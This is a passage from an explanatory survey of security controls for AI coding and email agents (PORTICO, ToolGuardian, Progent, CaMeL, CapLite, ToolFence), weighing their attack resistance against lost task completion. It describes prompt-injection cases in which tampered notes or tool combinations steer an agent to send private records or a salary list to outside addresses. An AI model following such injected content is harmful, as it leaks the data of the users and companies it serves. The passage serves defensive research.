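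In one example, a coding agent has to add a time limit to two files. It starts with access to only the first file and its test. When it requests access to the second file, PORTICO issues a temporary handle, an identifier that works only for that file and that subtask. Once the test passes, PORTICO cancels the handle, and the agent can no longer open or change the file, even if it remembers the file's name. The agent cannot end or extend the permission by saying it has finished, because PORTICO relies only on trusted events such as a test result.

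To test expiry on its own, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all ten. This confirms that expiry works, but not that it would prevent many real leaks, because every run deliberately included an attempt at reuse.

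In the broader test, which used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 coding runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) for a fixed list of permitted tools and files. Without the option to request more access, the completion rate was 21%. In another set of runs on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early, and some agents did not request it again.

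PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in these tests, but the same contracts defined both what it blocked and what counted as forbidden. A badly written contract would therefore have produced the same perfect score. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write. Withdrawing access to a sensitive file also does not remove its text from the agent's context. If the agent has already read a salary list, only a control on where data can go will keep it from sending the list out.

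### ToolGuardian's declared rules

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) checks each tool before an agent may use it and checks each call during the task. It first collects facts about the tool from its description, its activity on the operating system, a trial run with simulated services, and its source code. It then applies written rules to these facts to reach a decision. A rule might, for example, reject any tool that can both run commands and contact the internet.

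The test used eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of real MCP tools. With all the evidence except the source code, the rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 88% and an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.86. With the source code added, the rules rejected a seventh malicious tool. They also rejected two harmless tools, because the code revealed powerful abilities that administrators legitimately need. At every level of evidence, the rules placed restrictions on every harmless tool they admitted. The accuracy figure does not reflect the considerable inconvenience of these restrictions, and the study did not measure how many tasks they would prevent.

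The checks during a task covered 20 scenarios, and the rules decided all of them correctly. The researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar cases. A more informative comparison used ordinary program code with the same checks. The code also scored 20 out of 20, but it wrongly allowed four dangerous sequences after the researchers removed its rules about combinations of tools. In one scenario, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Either tool is acceptable alone, but together they could move private records to an outside service.

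How well the rules work also depends on who writes them. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, in which the agent's own model writes a policy for each task. A total of 676 attacks got through, on 14 of the 15 models tested, even though the policies also blocked many legitimate calls. ToolGuardian avoids this problem because people write and review its rules, but they have to foresee the dangerous combinations.

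### Related controls in products

Some products use parts of these designs. GitHub's Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing by default, and Copilot in Outlook follows one option in Meta's rule by leaving the user to send each draft. These controls limit particular actions, whereas CaMeL follows each value from its source to the tool that uses it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized, and that they must keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds. All these designs share that aim, but the guide is not evidence that OpenAI's own products track data as CaMeL does.

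### Whether strict policies block too much work

The measured losses support the common objection that strict controls make agents less useful. With Qwen3-max, CaMeL lost more than a third of the tasks that the unprotected agent completed. Few people would accept that loss in a general assistant, especially if they had never noticed an attack.

Even with no data policies, GPT-4.1 lost about half its completed tasks in one test because it could not plan well enough in advance. That loss should shrink as models improve, and the results for GPT-5.5 suggest that it already has. But better planning will not help with tasks like Anna's email, where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads.

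The benchmarks can also exaggerate the loss, because they have no user to answer questions. Xu and colleagues count every request for confirmation as a failed task. Their design, CapLite, allows an agent to send or change something only if the user's request states the recipient or object. In the example of Bob's notes, it would have to ask the user, because the request doesn't contain the address. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without protection. Confirmation requests explain only about a tenth of its failures, so a user who answered them would not recover most of the loss.

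Li and colleagues report a much smaller loss for ToolFence. An agent using it completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks, two percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent, and took 1.63 times as long. A model turns the user's request into detailed permissions, and ordinary software checks each call against them. If the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover, a separate model decides whether to add it.

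Part of that flexibility comes from a weaker check. ToolFence can require that a recipient's address come from Bob's notes, but an attacker's address in tampered notes would pass. CaMeL's policy in the earlier example would block that address because it compares the address with a list the attacker cannot edit. A company could use the looser check for meeting invitations and the stricter one for payroll files.

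CaMeL is most fairly compared with what the company would otherwise do. It looks restrictive next to an unprotected agent that can read private files and send mail, but if the company would otherwise refuse to give the agent a sending tool, CaMeL makes some additional work possible. Strict policies should interfere little with a payroll assistant that sends the same three reports every month, because someone can plan its steps in advance and its recipients rarely change. They will block much more of the work of a personal assistant that handles whatever arrives in the mailbox, and its owner may do better with an agent that can read everything but send nothing without approval.
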